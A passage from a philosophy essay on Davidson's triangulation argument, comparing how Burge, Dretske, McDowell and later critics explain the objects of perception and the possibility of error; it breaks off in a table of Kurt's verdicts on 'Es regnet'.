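Size constancy excludes the image on the retina as the thing perceived, but it doesn't exclude proximal stimulation altogether. The visual system has only stimulation to work with, some of which serves as a cue to distance. We could therefore list all the combinations of image size and distance cues that make something look 1.5 metres tall, such as an image of 2.55 millimetres with cues for 10 metres, or an image of 1.28 millimetres with cues for 20 metres. Given a healthy visual system, some combination on the list will produce the perception more reliably than a cow will, as Montminy argued in the case of Robinson and his banana.

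The best reply on Burge's behalf is that the patterns of stimulation on the list are quite unlike one another, and belong together because something 1.5 metres tall would normally produce each of them. A psychologist who wanted to explain why the visual system treats them alike would have to mention the heights of things in the world. The list specifies when the perception occurs but doesn't explain why those patterns are on it.

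Burge also argues from biology. Long before any animal could perceive, in his demanding sense of the word, animals ate, mated, found their way and escaped from danger. Biologists explain these activities in terms of food, mates, obstacles and predators. Burge thinks the kinds of things in these explanations are the most likely candidates for what animals later came to perceive. This counts against sense data, proximal stimulations and contrived objects such as collections of undetached rabbit parts.

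In the interview, Burge says that this argument excludes whole categories of candidates but doesn't settle the specific content of any perception. An animal must also be able to discriminate the thing it perceives from relevant alternatives by exercising constancies. Coliva explains that it need not be able to discriminate a body from a proximal stimulation or an undetached part. Those aren't relevant alternatives, because biologists don't need them to explain what the animal needs and does.

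Davidson might object that biologists are onlookers, and that Burge is letting them bring in their own categories. But Davidson answered this worry himself by saying that the lionesses' reactions to each other move the standard of similarity "into the realm of animal interests, where it surely belongs". A solitary lioness also has interests. When she is hungry, a gazelle will feed her whether or not another lioness is watching. If the interests of two lionesses can help determine what they are responding to, it is hard to see why a solitary lioness's interests can't help determine what she is responding to.

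### Dretske's several routes to one object

The philosopher Fred Dretske also thought that one animal could locate the cause by itself. His 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" begins with a creature too simple to do it. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere point them towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would harm them. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that their magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or equally that they correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field, which no longer leads to safe water.

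Dretske then imagines an animal that can detect a poison in two ways, perhaps by smell and by sight. Either way, the poison produces the same internal state, which makes the animal back off. The state can't represent just the smell of the poison, because the sight of the poison produces it without any smell. It can't represent just the look either, because the smell produces it in the dark. Both routes begin at the poison, so the state represents that poison is present. If something harmless that smells like the poison produces the state, the animal still backs off, but the state misrepresents what is there.

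Here, two senses of a single animal take the place of Davidson's two people. In one respect this works better than his version. Two people watching television may share the light in front of the screen, but the animal sees the poison by light and smells it by chemicals in the air, so the two causal routes from the poison to the animal share no intermediate stage.

Dretske saw that someone could still say the state represents a list of stimulations, namely the smell or the look. He replies that the animal can learn new signs of the poison. It might learn to back off when it hears a rustling sound that often comes with the poison, and later learn to respond to a certain kind of leaf. Each lesson adds to the list of stimulations that produce the state, and the list could keep growing. If the state represented whatever was on the list, its content would change with every lesson. Only the poison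 stays the same throughout, so Dretske concludes that if the state has a constant content, it must be the poison.

This goes beyond what Montminy considered in Robinson's case, but the "if" matters. Someone who thinks the state represents a list may accept that its content changes as the animal learns. The animal also meets the poison only through its senses, so a new stimulation joins the list by occurring together with stimulations already on it. We could describe the animal as responding all along to the original smell and look and to whatever has since come to accompany them. That description is clumsier than "poison" but fits the same behaviour. Learning also does not solve the aspect problem. If the poison always comes from one species of plant, the routes meet at the plant as well as at the poison.

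Burge objects to Dretske for a different reason. Dretske explains what a state represents in terms of its biological function, which in this example is to keep the animal away from poison. But a state can perform its biological function while being inaccurate. An animal that often flees from nothing may survive better than one that waits to be sure, and Burge adds that the extra running might make it stronger and more agile. He says in the interview that the representational job of perceptions is "to get something right, not to get something done". Burge also sees no need to explain representation in terms of biology or physics. Vision scientists already use the notion in their explanations, and he thinks the success of those explanations is enough to justify using it.

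### Getting something wrong alone

Burge can now give a better account of error than the one Davidson criticized. Suppose a dip in the ground makes the calf look 20 metres away when it is only 10. Its image is 1.28 millimetres high. The woman's visual system combines this with the mistaken distance, so the calf looks 1.5 metres tall, twice its real height. Her perception is inaccurate because the calf doesn't have the height her perception attributes to it. The same rule that explains why the cow looked the right size also explains this error. The perception would be just as inaccurate if the woman had spent her whole life alone.

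This is a serious account of one kind of error. It depends on Burge's claim that the visual system represents height, but he has argued for that claim without appealing to a second perceiver. He also explains why an ordinary process sometimes produces a false result, which Davidson didn't attempt.

The account explains much less about the fake cow. According to Burge, vision can attribute only a limited range of properties, such as shape, colour, texture, motion and position, and perhaps also being food, being dangerous or being a member of one's own species. It can't attribute being a cow. Suppose the farmer replaces the plywood with a fibreglass model that has exactly the shape, size and colour of a cow. The woman sees a brown thing of that shape, 1.5 metres tall, and her perception is entirely accurate. But when she says "That's a cow", her belief is false, and size constancy doesn't explain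 her mistake.

Coliva raises a similar difficulty in discussing how perception justifies belief. Someone sees a small, round, orange-coloured object. What she sees is compatible with "Here is an orange", "Here is an orange ball" and "Here's a round and orange candle". If her perception entitled her to believe whatever was compatible with it, she would be entitled to all three beliefs, though at most one can be true. If it entitled her only to beliefs that exactly matched it, they would all be as general as "Here is an orange round object". The same difficulty arises for content, because something besides the perception has to make her belief about oranges and not about balls or candles.

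In his later book *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022), Burge compares the content of a perception to a noun phrase such as "that brown body", not a whole sentence. A noun phrase can fit a thing well or badly, but uttering one isn't enough to make a true or false claim. Saying "That's a cow" does make a claim, and Davidson was asking how a creature can make such a claim falsely.

### Perceiving and judging

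Davidson knew about the perceptual constancies. In *Externalisms*, he says that we are born equipped to recognize colours when the light changes, and shapes "even when distance and perspective greatly alter what reaches the retina". He thought that children learn their first words for things they can already discriminate. But he didn't count discriminating as thinking. He allows that a creature alone might be born equipped to deal with endless contingencies and might learn to deal with more, but says that such a creature "is reacting appropriately; it is not judging."

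The farmer's automatic gate shows the strength of this position. Suppose he adds a rangefinder and programs the gate to multiply the height of the camera's image by the distance. The gate now opens for anything 1.5 metres tall at any distance, and a faulty distance reading can make it open for a calf. It has a kind of size constancy, and the farmer can explain its successes and failures with a single rule. But the gate doesn't think that the calf is a cow, because it doesn't think at all.

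Burge can answer that the gate, unlike an animal, has no activities of its own for perception to guide. He also holds that genuine constancy requires more than compensating for changes in stimulation. In his view, salmon returning to their home stream by smell don't perceive where the stream is, because the strength of the odour reaching them explains what they do. Coliva finds this odd, since the salmon seem to treat the odour as the same while its strength varies. Whoever is right about salmon, Burge can't use constant output alone to distinguish the woman from the gate, because the gate's output is constant too. He has to say that her visual system represents height and the gate doesn't, but constancy was supposed to explain that difference.

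Even if we accept that the woman's visual system represents height, Davidson can point out that perceptions and beliefs respond differently to correction. If someone tells her about the dip in the ground, the calf may still look as tall as a cow, but she will stop believing that it is. She can weigh what she sees against what she has heard, which is why we hold her responsible for a false belief but not for the way the calf looks. Davidson thought that a creature could weigh evidence in this way only if it understood that its beliefs might be false, and Burge's account of constancy does not explain this understanding.

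Burge agrees that perceiving is not judging, but he thinks Davidson demands too much of anyone who judges. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge has long opposed "hyper-intellectualization", including the idea that a creature must represent the conditions that make objective representation possible. An objective perception must be about something that doesn't depend on the perceiver, but the perceiver need not have any idea of this independence. Burge sees no reason why beliefs based on perception should require such an idea either.

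Ludwig gives this some support by pointing out that his walker on the hillside can give up her belief that she saw a man without having the concept of belief. She only has to think about men, trees and the hillside. A Davidsonian would ask what makes this the rejection of a false belief rather than the replacement of one state by another, as when the gate gets a better distance reading. Ludwig can appeal to the conflict among her beliefs, but Davidson would deny that a walker who has always been alone has any beliefs.

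Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, interprets Davidson as claiming only that we could never confirm that creatures without language think, not that they don't. This reading would bring Davidson closer to Burge, who doesn't claim that newborn babies have beliefs about cubes. But it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's insistence that his problem about solitary creatures is not one of verification.

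Burge's account of perception bears on Davidson's argument about belief. Davidson claimed that without a second creature nothing determines what the first is responding to, and this is a claim about responses as well as thoughts. The work on constancies gives us good reason to think it is false. A newborn baby can respond to the size of a cube, and a lioness to a gazelle, without help from anyone else. If Davidson is right that a solitary creature couldn't have the belief "That's a cow", the reason must be that the creature couldn't have the concept of a cow.

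Burge says less about how creatures get from perceptions to concepts. He holds that thoughts take their means of singling out particular things from perception and combine it with concepts that a thinker can use when those things are out of sight. Coliva considers this one of the least developed parts of the book. She compares the content of a perception, as Burge understands it, to a map, and asks how something like a map could become part of a thought that a person can reason with.

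Burge's explanation of the mistake made by the woman at the gate is partly social. In a well-known example from 1979, a man who has arthritis in his joints comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong because arthritis affects only joints, and his word "arthritis" means what it means to the doctors he relies on. If doctors had used the word for a wider range of ailments, a physically identical man could have had a different belief, and it could have been true. By the same reasoning, the woman's word "cow" excludes fibreglass models because she shares it with farmers and butchers. Davidson rejected this account of the mistake because he thought speakers need not mean what their neighbours mean.

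A solitary creature has no farmers or butchers to rely on, but Burge allows that people can acquire the concept of a natural kind in other ways, such as through contact with examples or by theorizing about it. A solitary woman might notice that one of the brown shapes in the field never eats or moves, and find that it is hollow when she taps it. She had grouped it with the cows, and from now on she will keep it apart. She might only have become more selective, like the infant monkeys that stop giving alarm calls at falling leaves, even though we want to say that she has discovered a mistake. Her visual system was equally accurate on either description.

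## McDowell: content from experience of the world, and Davidson's reply

On Burge's account, the woman at the gate sees a brown thing of a certain size and shape, and something other than her vision has to make her belief a belief about a cow. In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell gave experience more content. He argued that when nothing is misleading her, her experience presents her with the same fact that she goes on to believe, that there is a cow in the field. McDowell shared many of Davidson's views, including that nobody could have the idea of objective truth without language. But he thought Davidson had misunderstood how experience bears on belief, and by 2003 he was not sure he understood what problem triangulation was meant to solve.

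### Can an experience be a reason?

The dispute goes back to Davidson's claim, in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". Sensations may cause the woman at the gate to believe that there is a cow, but on Davidson's view only her other beliefs can support that belief, such as her belief that the farmer keeps his cows here.

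McDowell agreed with Davidson that bare sensations can't support beliefs. Lynch (2017), in *Triangular Normativity?*, divides the opposing view, known as the Myth of the Given, into two claims. The first is that sensation is the ultimate source of justification for our beliefs about the world. The second is that sensations have no conceptual content, which is content a person could believe or deny. The claims conflict because justification is a logical relation. The fact that a circle is red can justify the belief that it is coloured, but a red patch in somebody's visual field can't justify anything. Davidson gave up the first claim and kept the second, while McDowell did the reverse.

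McDowell's main reason concerned content. Davidson had argued that a person's beliefs must be mostly true, so we may presume that a belief is true if it fits well with the rest. McDowell objected that this assumes the person has beliefs. If the world only causes her to think things and never gives her a reason to think them, it is hard to see why her thoughts are about the world. Her thinking would be "frictionless spinning in a void". So McDowell, like Davidson in "Externalisms", was asking how the woman can have a belief about a cow, not just how she can be justified in holding it.

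According to McDowell, experience is a way of taking in facts. When the woman looks at a cow, she takes in the fact that a cow is in front of her, whereas with a perfect copy she only seems to take in such a fact. McDowell holds that the two experiences differ in more than their causes, even though she may be unable to tell the situations apart. On his view, they don't share an inner state that we then have to connect with something outside her.

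Crispin Wright suspected that McDowell had only added experiences to Davidson's web of beliefs. If it is puzzling how a belief can be about the world, it should be just as puzzling how an experience can be. McDowell had raised a similar difficulty about states in which things merely appear to be a certain way. As Ginsborg explains in *Reasons for Belief* (2006), McDowell answers that when someone perceives how things are, there is no gap between the experience and the world, because the experience is the fact becoming plain to them.

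This changes the distance problem. Davidson asked which of an utterance's many causes it was about, but McDowell begins with a woman who sees that there is a cow, so he has no chain of causes to choose from. The aspect problem returns, however, as a problem about which fact she takes in. If there is a cow in front of her, there is also an animal in front of her, and a brown surface. McDowell can say that she takes in the fact about the cow because she has the concept of a cow, and he holds that experience draws on the concepts a person has. But then her experience can't be what makes her concept exclude fibreglass models.

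McDowell later gave up the idea that an experience has the content of a whole sentence. Duica (2017) notes in *Triangulación y contenido objetivo* that McDowell instead gives experience "intuitional" content in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given", which he included in a 2009 collection. We could express such content by saying that someone sees brown, rather than that she sees that something is brown. This brings McDowell closer to Burge, who compared the content of a perception to a noun phrase. It also leaves more to explain about how the woman gets from her experience to the claim "That's a cow".

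### The brown sweater

McDowell's best-known argument for separating experience from belief uses an example about a piece of clothing. It is a green tie in an earlier version and a brown sweater in "Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective" (2003), his commentary on Davidson's book of that name. Duica discusses the sweater version in detail.

A man looks at a friend's sweater. It looks brown to him, but he thinks the light makes it impossible to tell colours, so he doesn't come to believe that it is brown. Later he realizes that the light was fine. He can then conclude, without looking again, that he had been seeing that the sweater was brown.

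McDowell infers that seeing that something is so can't just be a way of acquiring a belief. The man saw that the sweater was brown when he didn't believe it, and he had a good reason to believe it, though he didn't realize he had one. The fact was available to him in his experience, but his doubt about the light kept him from using it. McDowell finds nothing in Davidson's account that corresponds to this availability.

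The same thing could happen at the gate. The woman has heard that the farmer puts out plywood cows, so when she sees a real one she reserves judgment. The next day she learns that he had taken all the fakes in to repaint them. She can now say that she saw a cow yesterday, although she wouldn't have said so then.

Barry Stroud rejected this way of describing such cases, holding that a person who sees that it is raining thereby judges that it is raining. Ginsborg illustrates the objection with someone who sees a tarantula in the bathtub but assumes it is a lifelike replica put there as a trick. This person sees the tarantula, but it sounds wrong to say that they have taken in the fact that there is a tarantula in the bath. She doesn't consider this decisive, because people do say things like "Either I'm seeing that it's green or I'm having an illusion, and I don't know which", which makes sense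 only if someone can see that a thing is green without believing it.

Ginsborg's own objection relies on a distinction between two senses of "reason". Suppose someone believes that it has rained because the streets are wet. If we ask for her reason, she will mention the wet streets, a fact about the world. But to judge whether she is being reasonable, we ask what she believes about the streets, whether or not she is right. Davidson's slogan uses the second sense. Ginsborg argues that an experience can't be a reason in this sense if the person doesn't accept what it presents. For example, merely considering whether the moon is made of cheese gives nobody a reason to think it is edible.

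The sweater example seems to support her view. The fact that the sweater is brown certainly counts in favour of believing that it is brown. But if the man had believed this while still convinced that the light was deceptive, he would have been unreasonable, even though the belief was true and his eyes were working perfectly.

McDowell anticipated something like this. According to Duica, McDowell distinguishes two senses in which we can ask whether the man could have cited his experience as a justification at the time. He could have in one sense, because the fact was there before him, but not in the other, because his doubt stopped him from recognizing what he had. McDowell sees no reason to think that only the second sense matters.

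Duica replies that the example works against McDowell. The man holds back because of another belief, about the light, so his beliefs determine what he accepts, as Davidson would expect. McDowell also doesn't say how the man finds out that he was wrong about the light, perhaps from a friend or by switching on another lamp. This suggests that his having seen the colour supports his belief only once he also believes that the light was normal, though it doesn't show that he failed to see the colour. Davidson could say that the second belief is then part of his reason.

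Whoever is right about reasons, the example can't explain where content comes from. The man already has the concepts of a sweater and of brown, and knows that light affects how colours look. He is like someone looking at the plywood who has already learned what "cow" means. We would need a different example to find out whether a person who had always been alone could take in the same fact.

### Davidson's reply of 1999

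Davidson replied that McDowell had misread him, in the 1999 volume that also contains his exchange with Føllesdal. Liang (2002), in *Experience and Rational External Constraint*, quotes Davidson's complaint that he had connected causes with mental concepts since almost his first published essay. A person's reason for acting is also a cause of her action, and nobody could reason unless some beliefs caused others. So when Davidson said that the world causes beliefs, he didn't mean that reasons had no bearing on them.

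Liang points out that this doesn't settle the dispute. Even if some causes are reasons, Davidson still denied that experiences are. He said that the senses deliver perceptual beliefs, and that "these do have an ultimate evidential role". We can revise them in the light of later experience, memory and general knowledge of the world. If the woman walks up to the cow and finds a sheet of plywood, she has a new perceptual belief that conflicts with the old one. Liang suggests that a follower of McDowell would ask how an experience without content could give her any reason to change her mind. Davidson can easily answer that the new belief gives her the reason.

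Davidson rejected the idea of a state between the world's effect on the woman and her belief. He found it "entirely mysterious" what McDowell could mean by taking in a fact, unless McDowell meant that our thoughts are caused by the way the world is. Davidson suggested that perhaps McDowell thought the world causes an attitude "for which we have no word", and that we then decide whether to turn this attitude into a belief. Ginsborg considers the result a standoff. Davidson finds the idea of taking in a fact more mysterious than the idea of a belief, and McDowell thinks we can't understand what a belief is without the idea of taking in a fact.

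Davidson's reply also connects this older dispute with triangulation. McDowell had accused him of taking content for granted, and Davidson answered that he did have an account of it: "Central to my account of empirical content is the process of triangulation". Triangulation, he said, narrows down the relevant distal causes of perceptual beliefs and makes it possible to grasp the concept of objectivity. On this account, the content of a perceptual sentence is the type of cause repeatedly singled out as the cause of people's assent to it. But narrowing down the causes might still leave more than one, such as the cow and its brown surface.

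Liang doubts that this meets McDowell's demand, and he adapts a criticism that McDowell made of Robert Brandom. Davidson says that triangulation yields thought only when the two creatures communicate, and he holds that people who communicate interpret each other. But B can't interpret A's "Cow" unless he can already think about what is in the field. Appealing to B therefore doesn't help explain how anybody's thoughts could be about cows, because it assumes that B's already can be.

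Davidson agreed that he couldn't explain thought without presupposing it, but he didn't think anyone else could either. McDowell doesn't explain it in other terms, since experiences that present facts also have content. This circularity therefore seems no worse for Davidson than for McDowell. Liang thinks they disagree about which idea comes first. McDowell holds that we need to understand how experience gives people thoughts about the world before we can understand how they interpret one another, while Davidson holds that we learn what content is through interpretation.

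### All three ideas or none

McDowell criticizes triangulation directly in his 2003 commentary, but he first accepts much of Davidson's view. Duica reports that McDowell does not want to side with those who think that creatures without language have a point of view on the world of the kind that concerns theorists of knowledge. McDowell accepts that nobody can have the concept of objective truth without regarding herself as able to reach agreement with others. He also accepts that his having the concept of a table is bound up with his knowing that he can make himself understood when he talks about tables.

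McDowell objects to the special place that Davidson gives to other people. Three ideas are in play. The objective is how things are, whatever anyone thinks. The subjective is how someone takes them to be. The intersubjective is what different people can share or agree on. Davidson had said that these ideas depend on one another. But in several places he also said that we arrive at the idea of objective truth through the idea of intersubjective truth. McDowell argues that he can't have it both ways:

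1. If the three ideas depend on one another, nobody can have one of them without having the others.
2. If one idea is our route to another, we must have the first before we have the second.
3. So if the three ideas depend on one another, the idea of the intersubjective can't be our route to the idea of the objective.

McDowell's argument looks sound and exposes a fault in what Davidson wrote, but it doesn't refute the claim about solitary creatures. The ideas of buying and selling also depend on each other, and a sale still takes two people even though nobody could grasp one idea first and use it to reach the other. Similarly, creatures might acquire the three ideas together, but only if they have company. Verheggen puts Davidson's argument in roughly this way when she denies that either fixing what words mean or grasping objectivity comes before the other.

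McDowell then considers creatures that triangulate without having concepts, such as Davidson's lionesses. Each lioness reacts to the gazelle and to the other lioness, but neither has any idea that the other has a point of view. McDowell says that their interaction isn't even an instance of intersubjectivity. So even if thinkers must have a history of triangulating in this way, it wouldn't follow that intersubjectivity came first.

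This leaves Davidson with a dilemma. Triangulation between lionesses comes before the idea of objectivity but isn't intersubjective in McDowell's sense, while triangulation between two people who are talking is intersubjective but involves creatures who already have that idea. Davidson could reply that he never needed to call the lionesses' relation intersubjective, only to say that a creature needs this relation in order to become a thinker. He had long denied that the relation is enough for thought. But he then has to explain why a creature needs it, and he can't find the explanation in the connection between the three ideas.

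Davidson's suggestion that creatures make use of the triangle also puzzles McDowell. When McDowell judges something about a particular table, he doesn't direct his thought at it by relying on his confidence that others would understand him. That is surely true of an adult looking at a table, but Davidson can agree, because his claim is about the history that enables someone to make such judgments. McDowell's puzzlement is more apt when applied to that history. In "The Second Person", Davidson says that creatures must react to their interaction if they are to take "cognitive advantage" of the relation that gives their responses an object. It is hard to say what taking such advantage would be for a creature that doesn't yet have thoughts.

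### The dog without company

McDowell thinks we can find out what a creature is responding to by trying to make sense of what it does, without communicating with it. According to Duica, his example is Davidson's dog. We make sense of the dog's salivating by taking it as a response to the sound of the bell, and this doesn't require another dog.

Duica suggests that by choosing the sound and not the bell, McDowell is siding with Quine in favor of the proximal stimulus. That seems mistaken, because anyone in the room can hear the sound of a bell. Quine's stimulations were firings of one creature's own receptors, and nothing in McDowell's example suggests that the dog is responding to those.

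Davidson responded to McDowell later in the same journal issue, in *Responses to Barry Stroud, John McDowell, and Tyler Burge*. Duica and Lynch don't draw on that response, and the 1999 reply came too early to answer the new objections. But Davidson's general argument also applies to the dog, whatever he says in the 2003 response. He would say that when we make sense of the dog, we are sorting sounds and salivations in our own way. So if the dog has never interacted with another creature in the right way, the general argument implies that there is no fact for our description to get right.

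This is hard to believe about a dog. The sound matters to the dog because food has followed it, and this would be true even if nobody were trying to explain the dog's behaviour.

McDowell also thinks that children couldn't learn to talk unless they were already responding to the world. Duica reports that before a child has any words, its readiness to make sounds at things shows that it is directed towards them. We might add that an adult can teach the child to say "table" only if the child already notices tables. Davidson would accept most of this, because he thought that teacher and child must naturally group things in similar ways. He would add that the lesson works just as well if we describe the child as responding to the patterns that tables produce at its eyes, so its success can't show which description is right.

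Duica concludes from these passages that, for McDowell, a solitary subject's thoughts already have objective content. The passages support a weaker claim, that a creature's responses can be directed at the world without another creature's help, and McDowell has just allowed that the idea of objective truth requires language. A dog that responds to a sound doesn't have to believe that the bell is ringing. On this reading, McDowell rejects Davidson's account of how a response gets its object but agrees with him that a creature without language lacks the beliefs that interest theorists of knowledge.

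Tim Thornton's post *Triangulation* gives another reason someone sympathetic to McDowell might distrust triangulation. Thornton had been inclined to read Davidson's early work on interpretation as saying that meanings are real features of the world, even though only an interpreter can detect them. But in the introduction to his 2001 collection, Davidson calls triangulation "a performance that (when fully fleshed out) bestows a content on language", which he contrasts with grasping a meaning that is already there. Thornton worries that people would then count as thinkers simply because they took themselves and one another to be thinkers. He does not find this view in Verheggen's version, which puts much more emphasis on the difference between being right and seeming right.

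### Acquiring concepts and using them

Duica defends Davidson by distinguishing what a person needs to use a concept from what she needs to acquire it. He agrees with McDowell that nobody can use one of the three ideas without the others. But babies have none of them, and Duica says a baby's relations with other people come first in explaining how it acquires them. Each of the relations that produce the ideas contributes something the others lack.

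Duica thinks McDowell overlooked the most important kind of triangle. McDowell considers creatures without concepts and people who already talk. Duica adds the case of an adult who has language and a baby who doesn't. The adult treats the baby's noises as attempts to say something, rewarding some and correcting others. The baby can't interpret the adult, but it is sensitive to correction. Duica thinks this is enough to make the relation intersubjective, and he calls it linguistically conditioned triangulation.

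This answers the charge of inconsistency, because a child might depend on other people while acquiring the three ideas and still acquire all of them together. Duica's triangle also describes what happens in most families better than the example of two adults calling out "Cow" and "Vache".

Duica's triangle gives less support to Davidson's conclusion that a solitary creature couldn't think. Children acquire these ideas from adults, but that doesn't show that nobody could acquire them in another way. An adult who corrects a baby must also have acquired the ideas somehow. If every learner needed a teacher who already had them, nobody could have been the first to have them. Davidson might say that the ideas developed gradually among creatures none of whom had them at the start, but then Duica's triangle isn't the one that explains how thought is possible.

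A baby's sensitivity to correction also falls short of an understanding of error. Davidson said he couldn't explain how a child gets from one to the other. A baby that stops saying "cow" at ponies because its father frowns has changed its behaviour, much as the dog would if the bell stopped bringing food. Duica says the adult's attitude makes the exchange intersubjective from the beginning. That may describe the exchange well, but the adult's attitude is a fact about the adult and doesn't show when the baby has a concept.

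Duica keeps Davidson's claim that the idea of objectivity depends on other people, but drops his claim that nothing settles which cause a solitary creature is responding to. He says that a digital camera, an amoeba, a chimpanzee and a human being all form representations that respond to the objective world. Only human beings, in his view, go on to classify their representations as objective or subjective, and they need other people to do this. But if an amoeba's states can represent something in the world without the help of another amoeba, then something does settle what a solitary creature is responding to, and Davidson was wrong to deny it.

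Duica also tries to turn McDowell's dog and sweater examples into triangles. McDowell judges from the outside what the dog responds to and what the man saw, so each case has an observer as well as a subject and an object. Duica says the only thing missing is interaction between the observer and the subject. But Davidson thought this interaction was exactly what distinguished a participant from an onlooker. Also, if the man saw that the sweater was brown, he saw it whether or not McDowell was there to say so.

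### Where correctness comes from

Lynch sides with McDowell but thinks the argument of *Mind and World* has a gap. The argument starts from a principle that Davidson accepts. On this principle, a belief has the content that there is a cow in the field if the person is right to hold it when, and only when, there is a cow in the field. McDowell infers that the relation between a belief and the world must be a matter of correctness, not just of cause and effect. He concludes that the world must be able to justify beliefs through experience.

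The inference doesn't follow, because whatever makes a belief correct or incorrect need not also make it capable of being either. Which horse finishes first decides whether a bet is won, but it is a bet because two people agreed to certain terms. Similarly, Davidson can say that the animal in the field decides whether the woman's response, "That's a cow", is right, while her dealings with other people make it something that can be right or wrong. He can then treat the relation between her and the cow as a matter of cause and effect.

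Lynch says that McDowell never considers triangulation as an explanation of this kind, though he admits in a note that McDowell's 2003 paper briefly criticizes it. Duica's account of that paper largely supports Lynch. In it, McDowell asks whether other people give us a route to the idea of objectivity and whether a second creature is needed for a response to have an object. He doesn't ask whether the presence of others could make beliefs correct or incorrect while their relation to the world remained merely causal. But McDowell's remarks are more relevant than Lynch suggests. For Davidson, having the concept of objective truth is what allows a creature to understand that it can be wrong, so an objection to his account of that concept also applies to his account of error.

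Lynch tries to complete McDowell's case by showing that triangulation fails. He finds two stages in Davidson's explanation. In the first, each creature comes to expect certain reactions from the other, and sometimes these expectations aren't met. In the second, the creatures communicate. A speaker intends her listener to interpret her in a certain way, and she falls short of that intention if he can't. In "The Second Person", Davidson says that this intention provides the "norm".

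The second stage presupposes thought, since an intention has content just as a belief does. It also seems to account for the wrong kind of mistake. When the woman calls the plywood a cow, B understands her and she has done everything she intended as a speaker, but her belief is false. Davidson introduced the norm to explain how someone could make a mistake in speaking without breaking a shared rule. It may do that, but it doesn't seem to explain how someone could have a false belief.

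Other critics had already said that Davidson's explanation is circular. Lynch tries to show that nobody could improve on it by finding some further pattern in the creatures' behaviour. He compares the concept of an elk with the concept of falsity. There is nothing wrong with an animal being a moose instead of an elk, but a false belief has gone wrong. To have the concept of falsity, a creature must not only sort beliefs into two groups but also understand that beliefs ought not to be in one of them.

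Lynch then imagines two creatures that both say "That's true" of some utterances and "That's false" of others. One is a thinker who understands what truth is. The other doesn't, and says "That's true" whenever it would be inclined to make the same utterance itself. If both are inclined to make the same utterances, they will behave identically, and an interpreter who has only their behaviour to go on can't tell which has the concept. Interacting with another creature gives a creature more things to sort, including the other's reactions, but Lynch thinks that more sorting never amounts to an understanding of error.

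It isn't clear that Lynch has described two possible creatures. A thinker does more than give verdicts on what others say. When B tells her that the cow is plywood, she may walk over to look, ask him how he knows, or explain that the sun was in her eyes. If the other creature does none of this, an interpreter can tell the two apart. If it does all of it on every occasion, Davidson would say that it has the concept too. Lynch has to assume that a creature could lack an understanding of error without its behaviour ever showing this. Davidson rejected that assumption because he held that meaning is public.

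If such behaviour is enough to show that a creature understands error, this defence raises the question of why a solitary creature couldn't display it. The woman in Thornton's example, who checks her map and searches for pips under a bare blackberry bush, seems to act much like someone investigating a mistake. Lynch's argument is therefore more damaging to the special role of company than to the idea that behaviour settles what creatures think.

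Lynch believes that Davidson eventually changed his mind. On his account, Davidson held for most of the 1980s and 1990s that triangulation, with communication included, explains how creatures can be right or wrong. In "Externalisms" and in comments published with it, Davidson claimed only that triangulation is necessary, and denied that anyone could say what must be added to it to produce thought without already mentioning thought. The change may be smaller than Lynch suggests, because Davidson had described the basic triangle as necessary but not sufficient as early as 1992. But Lynch concludes that the later position threatens Davidson's reason for thinking that triangulation is necessary. Davidson thought so because nothing else explained the difference between being right and seeming right, and he loses that reason if triangulation doesn't explain it either.

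A necessary condition doesn't have to explain what it is necessary for. Fires need oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't. We know that fires need oxygen because they go out when we remove it. But Davidson can't point to a creature that failed to think because it was alone, so he needs an argument, and Lynch is right that the explanation of error was supposed to provide it.

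Lynch, like McDowell, thinks that an isolated creature would lack thoughts because its only relation to the world would be causal: "The problem with the creature is not that he is isolated". On this view, a companion wouldn't help if its relation to the world were also only causal. The creature needs experience that presents facts to it. McDowell doesn't claim to derive such experience from anything simpler, and by the standard that Lynch applies to Davidson, he hasn't explained where correctness comes from. He builds it into the relation between thinkers and the world from the start, whereas Davidson builds it into the relation between speakers. And since McDowell agrees that the idea of objective truth depends on being able to reach an understanding with others, he can't simply say that Robinson, alone on his island from birth, would see that there was a banana in front of him.

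## Davidson's radical interpreter: content from what prompts assent

Davidson's early account of observation sentences started from an interpreter who works out a stranger's language from scratch, and it relied on neither stimulations nor experiences that present facts. He called this radical interpretation, after Quine's radical translation. Quine's linguist pairs sentences of one language with sentences of another. Davidson pointed out that someone could do this without understanding either language, so he asked his interpreter to state the conditions under which the stranger's sentences are true.

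Suppose Helen, who speaks only English, wants to understand Kurt, who speaks only German. She begins by noting when Kurt holds the sentence "Es regnet" true. Davidson thought she could tell this before she knew what the sentence meant or what Kurt believed, perhaps because Kurt says it sincerely or nods when she says it to him. But Kurt holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If Helen knew one of these, she could work out the other, but she knows neither.

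Helen starts with the principle of charity. She assumes that Kurt is mostly right about things in plain view, so when he is standing in the rain he probably believes that it is raining. *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* (Gauker 2025) illustrates the next steps with the sentence "Es regnet". Helen looks for a circumstance common to the occasions on which Kurt holds the sentence true, and finds that it is generally raining near him. She then conjectures that "Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at that time. Her evidence is about when Kurt accepts the sentence, but her conjecture is about when the sentence is true, so it allows that Kurt may mistakenly accept the sentence when it is not raining near him.

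The conjecture also has to fit the rest of Kurt's language. Davidson borrowed a technique from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how a finite list of axioms can give the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences. In one of Gauker's examples, "Fido" refers to Fido and "ist ein Hund" applies to dogs, so "Fido ist ein Hund" is true if and only if Fido is a dog. Each word occurs in many sentences, so a wrong axiom for one word can give many sentences the wrong truth conditions. If Helen can make her theory much simpler by dropping an early conjecture, she drops it. Gauker doubts that anyone could produce such a theory of German in English, because many words have no exact equivalent. "Gewohnheit", for example, can mean a habit or a custom. Davidson came to think that these theories might cover only parts of a natural language, but "Es regnet" is one of the easiest cases.

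### Five days of weather

Suppose Helen records Kurt's verdicts on "Es regnet" for five days and considers three translations. The last three columns of the table show whether each verdict would be right under each translation.

| Day | What is happening | Kurt's verdict | "It's raining" | "Water is falling nearby" | "It looks like rain from here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Kurt is in the street in the rain | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
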